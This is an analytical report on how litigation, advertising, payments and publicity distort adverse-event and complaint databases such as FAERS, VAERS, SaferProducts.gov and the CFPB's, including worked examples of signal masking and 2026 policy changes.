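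Chen and colleagues also cite other large cohorts and meta-analyses that found no increase in IBD among isotretinoin users. Several studies found that acne itself was associated with later IBD, which could explain why some earlier research linked the drug to IBD. Isotretinoin users have acne, so comparing them with the general population would attribute to the drug a risk that comes with acne. Gupta and colleagues still describe the earlier findings as inconsistent. On the present evidence, isotretinoin probably does not cause IBD, and if it does, the effect is far too small to account for a PRR in the hundreds.

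Finding a signal like this one in a second reporting database can be falsely reassuring. Chen and colleagues checked their results in EudraVigilance, the European Union's system, and found a reporting odds ratio for IBD of 831, even higher than the 579 in FAERS. They took the general agreement between the databases as support for their findings, though they doubted the IBD signal. But 63% of the isotretinoin cases in EudraVigilance came from outside the European Economic Area. These may well include reports from American lawyers, in which case the two databases agree partly because they contain the same reports.

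Databases that receive few reports from lawyers make a better check. Qi and colleagues found a lawyer code on only two of the 1,127 reports about tenofovir disoproxil in Canada's database. The Canadian ratio for bone death was 6.24, almost the same as the ratio in American reports from health professionals, but it is based on just three cases.

Lawyers can also file large numbers of reports about a harm that is real. Docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug, has been the subject of US litigation over permanent hair loss. *Impact of Reporter Type on Signal Detection of Cancer Therapy-Induced Alopecia* found an extremely high reporting ratio for docetaxel and hair loss, which shrank markedly when the analysis included only reports from health professionals. This resembles the isotretinoin case, but clinical research has found more persistent hair loss after docetaxel than after paclitaxel, a related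 drug. Dismissing the docetaxel reports because lawyers sent them would have meant missing a real harm, even if the ratio was inflated.

### Do lawyers' reports hide other side effects?

Drug-safety analysts also worry that thousands of reports about the harm people are suing over could make other harms difficult to detect.

Rogers, Sarpatwari and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Lawyer-Submitted Reports on Signals of Disproportional Reporting*, tested this on side effects that doctors already knew about. Using FAERS reports from January 2004 to September 2015, they calculated the PRR for each year with and without the lawyers' reports. Each PRR was cumulative, so it included reports from earlier years. They did this for isotretinoin and birth defects, and for two cholesterol drugs, atorvastatin and rosuvastatin, and rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue. Isotretinoin and atorvastatin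 had both been the subject of major litigation over *other* harms. The largest changes were as follows.

| Drug and known harm | Year | PRR without lawyers' reports | PRR with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotretinoin, birth defects | 2006 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Isotretinoin, birth defects | 2013 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Atorvastatin, rhabdomyolysis | 2015 | 18.0 | 15.4 |

All three rosuvastatin pairs counted as signals in every year, with or without the lawyers' reports, and the team concluded that these reports "did not meaningfully distort" the signals.

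The conclusion depends on how one defines a signal. Rogers and colleagues required at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval with a lower bound of at least 1. Under Evans and colleagues' older threshold of 2, the lawyers' reports would have erased the 2013 signal for isotretinoin and birth defects, one of the best-established harms of any drug on the market. The timing also fits the lawsuits, since lawyers sent in thousands of reports about bowel disease between 2009 and 2014, which increased the number of isotretinoin reports that did not mention birth defects.

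Isotretinoin was already well known to cause birth defects, so recognizing that harm didn't depend on its PRR in 2013. But the database is meant to find unknown harms, which often first appear as weak signals based on a few reports. A 15% drop makes no practical difference to a PRR of 18, but it matters for a PRR of 2.2. The study therefore gives good evidence that strong, familiar signals remain detectable during a wave of litigation, but very little evidence about weak, new ones. It also didn't test the harms at issue in the lawsuits, so it doesn't contradict Stobaugh and colleagues, who studied the same drug but a different disease.

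Two FDA officials, Monica Muñoz and Gerald Dal Pan, answered in a letter to the same journal with an analysis of the whole database. *FDA Officials Explain When Litigation Can Impact Drug Safety Signals* (Brennan, 2019) reports that they used an algorithm to identify litigation-associated reports received through the end of 2018, then searched for signals with and without those reports. The two searches together produced 209,198 signals, about 90% of which appeared in both.

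About 4% of the signals, some 8,400, appeared only after the litigation-associated reports were removed. Each is a combination of a drug and a harm that an analyst using the full database would have missed. The most common harms in this group involved the kidneys: chronic kidney disease (74 signals), renal failure (59) and acute kidney injury (57). By subtraction, the remaining 6%, or about 12,500, appeared only when the litigation-associated reports were included. The most common harms in that group were injury (126), stroke (112) and pain (98). "Injury" and "pain" are vague terms, as one would perhaps expect in reports based on legal claims.

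The 90% agreement suggests that the three pairs Rogers and colleagues chose were typical. But an average over the whole database doesn't rule out distortion in the signals for kidney damage. The 8,400 in the letter, though, are statistical signals, and nobody has established how many correspond to real harm. Some would have appeared by chance, since removing any large set of reports pushes a few borderline ratios over the threshold.

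### How masking works

Masking can hide a signal for a drug that no one has ever sued over. Suppose Drug B has 1,000 reports, and 30 of them mention a certain harm. All other products have 100,000 reports, and 1,000 of them mention it. Lawyers then file 3,000 reports of the same harm in people who took a different drug, Drug A.

| | Drug B: mentions of the harm | All other products: mentions of the harm | PRR for Drug B |
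|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 1,000 of 100,000 (1%) | 3 |
| After 3,000 reports about Drug A | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 4,000 of 103,000 (3.9%) | 0.8 |

Drug B goes from showing a clear signal to appearing safer than average, though its own reports have not changed. The 3,000 new reports would have this effect even if they were all true. An analyst can remove the effect by recalculating without them, but only if the database marked them when they arrived.

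Lawyers' reports about a drug can also hide its other side effects. Muñoz and Dal Pan's example is metoclopramide, which speeds up the emptying of the stomach. Long-term use can cause tardive dyskinesia, a disorder of involuntary movements. *The metoclopramide black box warning for tardive dyskinesia* examined how FDA's warning about the disorder affected medical practice, adverse event reports and lawsuits. By the end of 2018, FAERS held 27,918 reports about metoclopramide, and the FDA officials classed 65% of them, or about 18,100, as litigation-associated.

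If 300 of the other 9,800 reports mentioned a rash and none of the 18,100 did, including the 18,100 would lower the share of the drug's reports that mention a rash from about 3% to about 1%. That could reduce a proportional reporting ratio (PRR) of 3 to 1.

The officials said that masking is worst when a high proportion of a drug's reports are associated with litigation and those reports are about something FAERS otherwise seldom receives. Both conditions depend on where lawyers' reports are concentrated, so their small share of the whole database is a poor guide to how much they distort it. In Qi and colleagues' data, lawyers filed 2.6% of all FAERS reports but 25.8% of those about bone death outside the jaw.

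Qi and colleagues also measured how much masking can lower reporting odds ratios. They took 34 drugs that have no plausible connection with bone death, such as antihistamines and statins. These should have had a ratio of about 1, but the median was 0.16. The team then removed every report that named one of six osteoporosis drugs or six antivirals from the tenofovir litigation as a suspect drug. Those reports contained 58% of all cases of bone death. The median for the 34 drugs rose to 0.38, and 43 drug names newly met all the criteria for a signal. For prednisone, a steroid known to damage bone, the ratio rose from 8.1 to 19.4.

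Litigation caused only part of that masking. The osteoporosis drugs are known to be associated with bone death in the jaw, which reporters sometimes file under the general term. Well-founded reports about a common side effect mask other signals in the same way as lawyers' reports. Most of the 43 newly visible drugs also treat diseases that could themselves explain the bone damage. The order of the main signals hardly changed, so masking would matter less to an analyst deciding which drugs to examine first than to one relying on a fixed threshold.

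*Identifying High‐Risk Medications for Drug‐Induced Dystonia* may contain another example. The study found signals for dystonia, a disorder of involuntary muscle contractions, with metoclopramide and, less expectedly, with the nausea drug ondansetron. According to the paper, legal professionals submitted a substantial proportion of the reports. If most of those reports were about metoclopramide, they would have raised the comparison figure for every other drug, and the true ratio for ondansetron would be higher than the published one.

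### Does lawyers' advertising bring in reports?

Drugmakers in court often argue that advertising by plaintiffs' lawyers produced the reports against them. *Does Attorney Advertising Stimulate Adverse Event Reporting?* (Tippett and Chen, 2020) gives several examples. In the Accutane litigation, the company's lawyer asked the plaintiffs' expert whether advertisements had stimulated some of 369 reports. In a case against Pfizer over the drug Neurontin and suicide, an expert presented a graph of suicide reports with four years shaded and labeled "publicity bias", and said that reports from well after the publicity began "do not mean much". The graph did not separate advertising from other publicity or show how much there had been of either. The judge refused to admit the testimony because the shaded years fell outside the legally relevant period.

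That expert was Sheila Weiss Smith, who presented the signal inflation figures with Schluterman the following year. Like Mark Geier, she both researched reporting databases and worked as an expert witness. An expert's work for one side is a reason to check the figures. Anyone can check the signal inflation factor, because FAERS is public and the calculation is simple.

Elizabeth Tippett, a law professor, and Brian Chen, a public health researcher, wanted to replace such arguments with data. Law firms and the companies that refer clients to them spend about $114 million a year on television advertisements about drug and device injuries. Tippett and Chen matched records of 53,765 national broadcasts of these advertisements between June 30, 2015, and June 30, 2016, with 412,901 FAERS reports on 28 groups of drugs. For each drug and week, they tested whether more advertising led to more reports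 a week later, after allowing for Google searches, news coverage and FDA safety actions. They also tested delays of up to four weeks, and of one and two months.

The study found no statistically significant link between advertising and reports, including reports from lawyers. The number of reports rose with Google searches, and it was about 19% higher in the week after an FDA safety action and about 9% higher after news coverage. Lawyers filed 6% of the reports, but testosterone pushed up that average because lawyers filed 68% of its reports. For the median drug, lawyers filed 0.6%.

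Tippett and Chen offer some plausible reasons for the result. The advertisements ask viewers to call a law firm and generally don't mention reporting to FDA. Lawyers may tell clients not to discuss their cases with anyone, because the other side could later use an inconsistent statement against them. Viewers may also distrust medical information from a law firm.

In Schachtman Law's *Lawsuit Industry Advertising Indirectly Stimulates Adverse Event Reporting*, Schachtman objects mainly that the study allowed too little time between an advertisement and a report. After an advertisement persuades someone to call, a law firm's staff interview the caller, obtain a signed agreement and medical records, and assess the claim. Only then would the firm send a report to FDA. A study that looks one or two months ahead would miss a process that takes six months. He also points out that the data left out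 local television, and that the study included no calculation of how large an effect it could have detected.

The objection about delay is sound, and Tippett and Chen's account of the advertisements supports it, since people who call a law firm have no reason to file a government form the same week. Schachtman's complaint that the paper gives no confidence intervals is less convincing, because readers can calculate them from the standard errors it prints. The monthly results are consistent with a doubling of advertising leading to anything from 4% fewer reports to 15% more. The study therefore makes a large immediate effect unlikely but does not rule out a modest one.

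Tippett and Chen argue that their method must have been sensitive enough, because it did detect the effect of FDA actions. But other research on FDA alerts has had mixed results. Moore and colleagues describe a test by Hoffman and colleagues on 100 drugs. For 21 drugs, reports rose by at least 1% after a safety alert, but for 25 others, a similar rise followed a randomly chosen date with no alert. Reports go up and down for many reasons, so some increases that researchers attribute to publicity may be coincidence.

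Both sides cite the testosterone data as support. Advertising about testosterone was heavy in the summer of 2015 and then declined. Lawyers filed few reports that summer, then filed them in bursts many weeks after the advertising peak and again in early 2016. Schachtman puts the delay at about six months and considers it clear evidence that advertising recruits clients, whose lawyers then file reports in bulk. Tippett and Chen think the gap suggests that something other than advertising determined the timing. Data on one drug over one year can't show which interpretation is right, though Schachtman's at least explains why lawyers would file so many reports at once.

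Manufacturers may also have contributed to the bursts. They have to tell FDA about side effects they learn of, including those in lawsuits against them. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, warns that FDA has little sympathy for companies that decide for themselves which claims are frivolous. If several hundred people sue in the same month, the company may have to send several hundred reports, even if none of the plaintiffs' lawyers contacts FDA. To distinguish these reports from those sent by law firms, researchers would need to know when clients signed up, when they sued and who first sent each case to FDA.

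## Vaccine reporting in 2026: faster publication and payment for reports

Lawsuits, legal duties to report, and news coverage can all bring in reports that nobody would otherwise have sent. In October 2026 the US government proposed another incentive, paying doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries. By then VAERS had received far more reports about COVID-19 vaccines than it ever did about thimerosal, and FDA had started publishing adverse event reports daily.

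### The COVID-19 surge

VAERS processed 340,522 reports about the two mRNA vaccines in the first six months of the US vaccination campaign (Rosenblum et al., 2022, *Safety of mRNA vaccines administered during the initial 6 months of the US COVID-19 vaccination programme*). At the pace of the 1990s, VAERS would have taken about 29 years to receive that many. Americans had received about 298 million doses, or roughly 880 doses for every report. About 92% of the reports described events that were not serious, and 4,496 described deaths.

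The reporting rules had also changed. Under the emergency authorizations for these vaccines, FDA required vaccination providers to report any death after a dose, whatever they thought had caused it. If a man of 85 died of heart failure three weeks after his shot, the provider had to report his death to VAERS. Few doctors would have reported the same death after a flu shot in 2015, so differences in death reports between the two vaccines partly reflect the different rules.

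Many people made that comparison anyway, or used the death count on its own. In May 2021 the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting a COVID-19 vaccine in about four months, or roughly 30 a day. VAERS did hold about that many reports. But nearly 0.9% of Americans die in an ordinary year, so among 100 million people about 17,000 will die in a week, vaccinated or not. Although the law required deaths after vaccination to be reported, VAERS evidently received reports of only a small fraction of the coincidental ones. A count of 3,362 is consistent with the vaccines having killed some people or none.

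The same surge in reports helped expose a real side effect, myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle). In *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, Oster and colleagues (2022) reviewed 1,991 VAERS reports of myocarditis and found that 1,626 (82%) met the medical definition. The rate was highest in boys aged 16 and 17 after a second dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, at about 106 cases per million doses. COVID-19 itself also raised the risk of myocarditis, from 9 to 150 cases per 100,000 people, according to *How a Federal Vaccine Safety Database Became a Magnet for Misinformation*. Oster and colleagues had a good count of doses and a condition that blood tests and scans can confirm, both of which are usually missing from VAERS.

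### What VAERS checks

VAERS staff may ask for health records when they follow up a serious report, according to CDC's notice to users of the data, reproduced in Techdirt's *Vaers stories*. They do not obtain records for every report, so one about a sore arm or a rash will usually stay as the sender wrote it. Health records can confirm that a patient had myocarditis and when it began, but not that the vaccine caused it.

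The reporting form also warns that knowingly filing a false VAERS report violates a federal law on false statements (18 U.S. Code § 1001), with penalties that include fines and imprisonment. This may discourage hoaxes, but the law doesn't apply to a parent who sincerely blames a vaccine for a real illness, or to a lawyer who accurately reports a client's diagnosis.

### A retracted paper on infant deaths

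In 2021 the journal *Toxicology Reports* published a paper on VAERS and sudden infant death by Neil Miller, a writer known for books critical of vaccines. Miller counted 2,605 infant deaths reported to VAERS from 1990 through 2019. Of these, 58% occurred within three days of a vaccination and 78% within a week. Miller reasoned that if vaccines played no part, the deaths should have been spread more evenly over the following weeks.

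That expectation would be reasonable if VAERS received all the deaths or a random sample of them, but people are much more likely to report a death that follows soon after a shot. Suppose 600 infants die of causes unrelated to vaccines, ten on each of the 60 days after vaccination. If doctors and parents report half of the 70 deaths in the first week and 2% of the 530 later ones, VAERS will receive 35 reports from the first week and about 11 from the rest. Roughly 76% of the reported deaths will then fall within a week of vaccination, close to Miller's figure, even though vaccines caused none of them.

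The publisher, Elsevier, has since removed the article. In its notice, Elsevier cited the limits of passive reporting, including the "expected temporal clustering of events independent of causality", and judged that Miller's method did not support his conclusions. Miller disputes the grounds for removal. Before the article was removed, Aaron Siri, formerly the personal lawyer of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had cited it to a federal vaccine panel to support changes to the childhood vaccine schedule.

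On June 11, 2026, Kennedy wrote to the journal's editor-in-chief, Lawrence Lash, to demand an explanation for the retraction. In *RFK Jr. Insists Scientific Journal Explain Retraction Of Anti-Vaxx Article He Liked*, Geigner (2026) considered the letter inappropriate from a sitting health secretary and pointed out that the journal had already given its reasons. It is fair to ask why the journal took five years to give them, since the weakness was visible in 2021. Lash returned to the journal only after it had published the paper, and he has retracted other articles published before his return.

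### The new FDA platform and the fate of VAERS

FDA launched its Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) on March 11, 2026. The agency scheduled the older databases to join in two stages.

| Older system | What the reports are about | Planned move to AEMS |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS | Drugs, biologics, cosmetics, color additives | March 2026 |
| VAERS | Vaccines | March 2026 (display of data) |
| AERS (two databases) | Animal drugs and animal foods | March 2026 |
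| MAUDE | Medical devices | May 2026 |
| HFCS | Human foods and dietary supplements | May 2026 |
| CTPAE | Tobacco products and e-cigarettes | May 2026 |

The older databases cost about $37 million a year to run, and FDA expects to save about $120 million over five years. It also expects fewer freedom-of-information requests, because it now publishes reports daily in AEMS instead of quarterly.

CIDRAP's *FDA announces AEMS, new adverse-event database to replace VAERS* noted that it was unclear how anyone would assess the credibility of reports published in real time. But quarterly publication did not mean that FDA had verified the reports either. The main new risk is probably speed. If a news story or lawsuit brings in 500 reports this week, journalists and lawyers can cite the rise next week, while the story or lawsuit is still prompting more. Researchers looking for new problems also get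 the reports a few months sooner.

People still file vaccine reports in VAERS, and AEMS is a new place to read them, so the statement that AEMS replaced VAERS was at best half true. FDA listed VAERS among the systems to be replaced, but added that it would "display VAERS data" and that it manages VAERS jointly with CDC. *RFK Jr. Announces New Clinic for People Injured by Vaccines* (Stieber, 2026) reports that CDC asked for bids on an overhaul of VAERS in August 2026 and awarded the contract on September 28. In October the health department was still inviting doctors to send reports to VAERS.

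### What a disclaimer can do

Users must accept a disclaimer, which the law firm Reed Smith has reproduced in full, before they can search AEMS. Besides the usual warnings about unverified reports and unproven causes, it says that the data alone cannot show how often an event occurs, whether it is becoming more common, or whether one product is riskier than another.

Reed Smith's lawyers, who write from the defense side of drug and device cases, expect the disclaimer to help them in court, though not to stop experts from misusing the data. If a plaintiffs' expert uses AEMS counts to argue that a drug caused an injury, defense lawyers can ask why the expert accepted terms that rule out that use.

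The warning is likely to have less influence outside a courtroom, because nobody cross-examines a television host or the author of a social media post. Many people who repeat a count have never opened the database, so they have never seen the warning. CDC's VAERS search page has a similar notice that users must also acknowledge, and counts from VAERS still circulate without it.

A disclaimer also comes too late to affect what people submit. If lawyers file a thousand reports, the warning stays the same and the PRR is still distorted. The AEMS terms mention under-reporting, and the dashboard's list of limitations adds duplicates, but neither mentions lawsuits, publicity or payment. A careful reader would learn that the counts may be too low, but would get little help recognizing a rise that someone had stimulated.

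### The October 2026 package

HHS (2026) announced a set of actions on vaccine injuries on October 8. There were four:

- a clinic at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), open since October 5, for people who report health problems after vaccination;
- a proposal by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) to pay physicians for reporting suspected injuries to VAERS;
- a requirement that electronic health records capture adverse events related to vaccines;
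- an update of VAERS that will let people file reports from a phone.

The department argues that the existing systems miss injuries and that officials have ignored the people who suffer them. KFF Health News' *What RFK Jr. Isn’t Talking About* quotes its spokesperson, Emily Hilliard, as saying that VAERS and the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which uses health plans' medical records, were "designed to fail". Kennedy said that injured people had been "marginalized, vilified, demonized, and gaslighted". Some patients agree. NIH treated Brianne Dressen, who co-founded a patients' group, in 2021 after an injury from AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. She told Stieber that health authorities were listening to people like her for the first time in years.

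Critics doubt the department's motives. Kennedy founded an anti-vaccine group before taking office and has since dismissed all 17 members of CDC's vaccine advisory committee (Aboulenein, 2026, *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*). Peter Marks, who led FDA's vaccine center until 2025, has said he left partly because he resisted giving Kennedy unrestricted access to VAERS, according to Fierce Pharma's *In compensation push, HHS gears up to draft COVID vaccine injury table*. But serious critics of VAERS accept that under-reporting is real, whatever Kennedy's motives are.

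In an opinion piece for CIDRAP, the physician Jake Scott agrees that VAERS should be easier to use, writing that anyone who has filled in its form during a clinic day knows why doctors don't report more. Scott objects to the payment and the clinic, writing that both collect attributions without verifying them. Scott expects both to increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not more people are injured.

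How far that is true of the payment depends on its terms. In July, CMS had proposed a new billing code for the "diagnosis and treatment of vaccine adverse effects", which is probably the payment HHS meant in October. AAFP's *Summary of the CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule* (2026), written for family doctors, says the doctor must document that the problem followed a vaccination and make a medically appropriate assessment to rule out other causes. Medicare would pay for each 15 minutes of the doctor's time, on top of the ordinary fee for the visit. The summary contains no requirement to file a VAERS report, so the October proposal may have added one.

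These conditions are stricter than VAERS requirements for other reporters, and if they apply, Scott's "neither verifies" seems too strong. Read literally, though, they let doctors bill for the extra time only if they find no other explanation, such as a virus. Paying for the assessment regardless of its result would remove that bias. Even an honest and thorough assessment can only exclude the causes a doctor knows how to test for, and many illnesses that begin by coincidence after a vaccination have no identifiable cause.

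CMS says it finalized the 2027 fee schedule on November 4. If the final schedule includes the code, doctors can use it from January 1, 2027. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so the first effects would appear in reports about vaccines for older adults, such as flu and shingles vaccines, and hardly at all in reports about infants.

Paying doctors for reports is unlikely to increase the reporting of all events equally. Doctors would probably report more of the vague, lasting complaints that take up consultation time, such as fatigue and dizziness, and the PRRs for those complaints would rise. If payment doubled the reporting of every event after every vaccine, the counts would double but each PRR would stay the same, because the ratio compares shares. When researchers suspect that litigation has distorted a signal, they recalculate the ratios from health professionals' reports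 alone. That would not help here, because the paid reports would come from health professionals.

Scott's criticism fits the clinic less well. Doctors can examine patients to confirm that they are ill, which isn't possible with a report form, and patients need care whatever made them sick. On October 19 Bhattacharya and Powers (2026), in *Statement from NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya*, described a new NIH center that will study health problems after infections as well as after vaccinations, which could allow some useful comparisons. But a clinic sees only people who come to it, and many will come because they already suspect a vaccine, so it can't establish how often vaccines cause an illness. Gorski (2026), in *RFK Jr. is definitely coming for your vaccines (part 12)*, calls the clinic a likely sham because HHS opened it without announcing a budget, structure or leader.

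Electronic records could improve the evidence more than the other three measures, because they also cover people who were vaccinated and stayed well, and people who were never vaccinated. Researchers used such records to test the RotaShield signal. If the records hold every diagnosis and every vaccination with its date, researchers can compare vaccinated and unvaccinated people themselves. But the result will be another collection of suspicions if the software stores an event as vaccine-related only when a doctor labels it that way.

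Compensation gives people another reason to report a suspected injury. According to Aboulenein, the federal vaccine program has awarded roughly $5 billion for about 12,300 claims since 1988. HHS has been preparing a list of injuries eligible for compensation after COVID-19 vaccination. People can make a claim without filing a VAERS report, but that program still led to VAERS reports, and the new list could do the same for COVID-19 vaccines.

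## Consumer complaint databases that check reports before publishing them

VAERS and FAERS publish reports without checking that they are true. Two other US databases publish consumer complaints only after the company concerned has had a chance to respond. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) runs SaferProducts.gov, which covers goods people use at home, at school and in sports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) runs a database of complaints about lenders, debt collectors, credit bureaus and other financial companies.

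### The rules of SaferProducts.gov

CPSC had collected accident reports for decades. But before releasing one that identified a manufacturer, it had to notify the company and take reasonable steps to make sure the information was accurate. After a series of product recalls in 2007 and 2008, Congress ordered a public database and exempted the reports in it from those rules. The database, SaferProducts.gov, opened on March 11, 2011.

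The 2008 statute, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, lets consumers, government agencies, health professionals, child-care providers and public safety bodies file reports. A report must describe the product, its manufacturer, and an injury, illness or death, or a risk of one. The reporter must give contact details, confirm that the report is accurate to the best of their knowledge, and agree to publication.

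1. CPSC sends the report to the manufacturer within five business days if it can. It passes on the reporter's contact details only with written consent, and the company may use them only to verify the report.
2. The manufacturer can comment, and can ask CPSC to publish the comment with the report. It can also claim that the report is materially inaccurate, which CPSC defines as false or misleading on a point that would affect a reasonable consumer's decision about the product.
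3. CPSC publishes the report within ten business days of sending it to the manufacturer. Since August 2011 it has had up to five more days if the manufacturer claims an inaccuracy or the report lacks a model or serial number.
4. If CPSC agrees that something is materially inaccurate, it must leave it out, correct it or add a correction. The same applies to reports it has already published.

None of these steps establishes what caused the harm. CPSC explained in its final rule, *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2010), that Congress had asked for reports of incidents, not findings about their causes, and had set deadlines too short for such findings.

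### Lawyers as consumers

CPSC had first proposed an extra category of reporter, "Others", to include attorneys, investigators and trade associations. Some commenters objected that Congress had meant to exclude people with a financial motive. CPSC dropped the category but counted attorneys as consumers, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Publicly Available Consumer Product Safety Information Database* (2025) still lists them that way. The agency argued that Congress would not want it to reject a report of a death just because the family's lawyer had sent it.

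That is a good reason to accept lawyers' reports, but a poor reason to label them as consumers' reports. The rule requires each published report to show the reporter's category, so that readers can take the reporter's perspective into account. A reader who sees "consumer" can't tell whether a parent or a law firm sent the report. Researchers could recalculate the isotretinoin figures only because FAERS has a separate code for lawyers.

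CPSC also refused to exclude old incidents, though several commenters wanted a limit of one year. People keep products for a long time, and some report an accident only after they hear about a recall in the news. The agency instead required reports to include the date of the incident. The date would help an analyst recognize stimulated reporting, because a lawsuit would probably bring in many reports at once about accidents from years earlier.

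The agency rejected some checks because it feared they would discourage honest reporters. It decided against confirming email addresses and left out a warning, included on the VAERS form, about the penalties for false reports. But it added a test to block automated submissions. Its software also looks for possible duplicates, which staff link so that three accounts of one fire are not mistaken for three fires.

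### What the manufacturers' replies caught

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the site's first four months in *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2011). The commission had received 5,464 reports by July 7, 2011. Of these, 2,084 (38%) contained everything needed for publication, and 1,847 had appeared on the site.

Manufacturers had made 223 claims of material inaccuracy, about one for every nine reports that met the requirements. CPSC accepted 149 claims in full and 18 in part, and rejected 43. It accepted the 149 for these reasons:

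| Reason | Claims accepted in full |
|---|---|
| The report named the wrong manufacturer | 119 |
| It described no harm or risk of harm | 14 |
| It did not show that the product was the source of the problem | 5 |
| The product was outside CPSC's authority | 4 |
| Other reasons | 7 |

The right of reply was mainly useful for correcting reports that named the wrong manufacturer. A parent can describe a child's burn accurately but misidentify the company that made the heater. That company will usually know immediately that the heater isn't theirs, while CPSC might need days to find out.

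Manufacturers' replies did much less to correct mistakes about cause. In one of the five cases, a technician had traced a gas leak to a loose pipe, but the report blamed the stove. Few manufacturers will have such clear evidence within ten days. One told GAO that a company might have to get the product from the customer and have a laboratory test it. CPSC rejected 43 claims, 35 of them because the manufacturer had not proved its case. Two industry representatives said that small companies might need legal help they could not afford, though two manufacturers said simple claims were easy to make.

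CPSC held back 3,380 reports that did not meet its requirements, far more than manufacturers kept off the site. Some were about products that other agencies regulate, and CPSC forwarded those. But when a report lacked required information, CPSC generally did not ask the sender for it. A short email might have allowed CPSC to publish many of these reports without weakening any of its checks.

Companies' replies seldom delayed publication much. Of the published reports that drew a reply, 94% appeared within the ten business days. However, if the reporter names the wrong manufacturer, the ten days start again when CPSC sends the report to the right one.

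The number of people the process deterred is harder to measure, because someone who gives up leaves no report. Among those whose reports appeared, 17% did not let CPSC give their contact details to the manufacturer. Some of them might not have reported at all if the law had required it. In GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2013), auditors asked 37 consumers to try the website, and some said that having to register might stop them from finishing a report. None of the 37 had heard of the site before, so the database may have missed more reports because people didn't know about it than because of its checks. Safety Research & Strategies' *Triple Threat* puts the total by January 2013 at only 12,030 reports. Those were spread over thousands of products, so a law firm with 200 clients could easily supply most of the reports about a single product.

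### Company Doe

The first major fight over a report began in 2011, when a local government agency told CPSC about an infant's death. The report suggested a link to a baby carrier. The manufacturer disputed the link, claimed that the report was materially inaccurate, and sued when CPSC decided to publish it anyway. According to Insurance Journal (2011), the family had not filed the report, and the rules did not require the reporter to have firsthand knowledge.

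Judge Alexander Williams Jr. let the manufacturer sue as "Company Doe" and sealed nearly all of the court record. Consumer Federation of America (2012), which opposed the secrecy, says the case ran for nine months out of public view. Williams ruled for the company in July 2012, and the court released the opinion in October with key passages blacked out. Crowell & Moring's *Federal Court Holds that CPSC's Decision to Publish Report of Harm* (2012) quotes his finding that the decision to publish was "arbitrary and capricious". In his view, CPSC had relied on odds "significantly lower than a coin flip" that the product was related to the harm.

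CPSC dropped its appeal, but consumer groups kept challenging the secrecy. In April 2014 a federal appeals court held that sealing the record had violated the public's right of access and that the company should not have been allowed to use a pseudonym, as Mintz's *4th Circuit Unmasks Company Doe, Unseals Entire Record in CPSC Database Case* (2014) reports. The manufacturer then identified itself as Ergobaby, according to Claims Journal (2014).

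Williams may well have been right about this report. A parent who read it could have stopped using a safe carrier, and the company could have lost sales over a death its product did not cause. But requiring every report to show that a connection is more likely than not would defeat the purpose of an open database. The RotaShield reports could not have met that standard in July 1999, yet they prompted the studies that followed.

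The case also shows that a right of reply can favor companies that can afford lawyers. Ergobaby turned the statute's delay of a few days into a permanent block on publication, and for more than a year the public could not see even a censored account of the dispute. Ergobaby won, but its lawsuit brought the report far more attention than a database entry would probably have received.

### Checking that the complainant is a customer

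The CFPB sends each complaint to the company it concerns. Under its long-standing rules, the CFPB adds the complaint to its public database once the company confirms a commercial relationship with the consumer, or after 15 days if the company has not responded. The time limit prevents a company from blocking publication by ignoring the complaint.

This check can catch hoaxes and mistaken identity. If someone complains about a loan from a bank that never lent to them, the bank can say so. But the check does not establish whether the complaint is accurate. A real customer can be wrong about a fee, and a company can confirm the relationship while denying everything else.

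The check does little to screen complaints about the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. They keep files on most American adults, so almost anyone who complains about them has a genuine connection, just as almost anyone could truthfully claim to have used a popular AI chatbot. Complaints about credit reporting account for most of the recent growth in complaints to the CFPB.

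### Five million complaints

The CFPB received more than 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, puts the 2025 figure at more than 5.8 million in *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, which fits the CFPB's statement that the number had grown by more than 3,700%. Complaints of all kinds rose from 3.2 million in 2024 to 6.6 million in 2025, according to Berry (2026), in *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse*, so only about 800,000 of the 2025 complaints concerned anything other than credit reporting. This creates the same masking problem, because an analyst who compares shares of complaints could see mortgage complaints appear to shrink while their number stayed the same.

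The CFPB blames credit-repair firms, which charge people to improve their credit records and use the complaint process as a business tool. It also blames social media influencers who urge their followers to complain and AI tools that can file on a person's behalf. These causes overlap, and the agency does not estimate how many complaints each produced. A bankers' group quoted in National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes* described a growing number of complaints with boilerplate language and accused some credit-repair firms of posing as individual consumers.

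Chi Chi Wu of the National Consumer Law Center disagrees. In National Mortgage News' *CFPB accused of siding with credit bureaus on complaints*, Wu attributes the numbers to mistakes in credit reports and accuses the CFPB of suppressing complaints at the industry's request.

The CFPB's figures give each side some support. The three bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with "non-monetary relief", such as a correction or deletion, in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. That is a rise of about 60%, while credit-reporting complaints roughly doubled, so the added complaints seem to have succeeded less often. Still, about 800,000 more complaints ended in relief than the year before.

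Even a deletion does not prove that the credit report was wrong. A critic quoted in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* says credit-repair firms often dispute every negative entry, hoping an overloaded bureau will remove accurate ones. The CFPB also found that companies had used the relief category in different ways. But a complaint written by software from a template may describe a real error.

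### The new barriers

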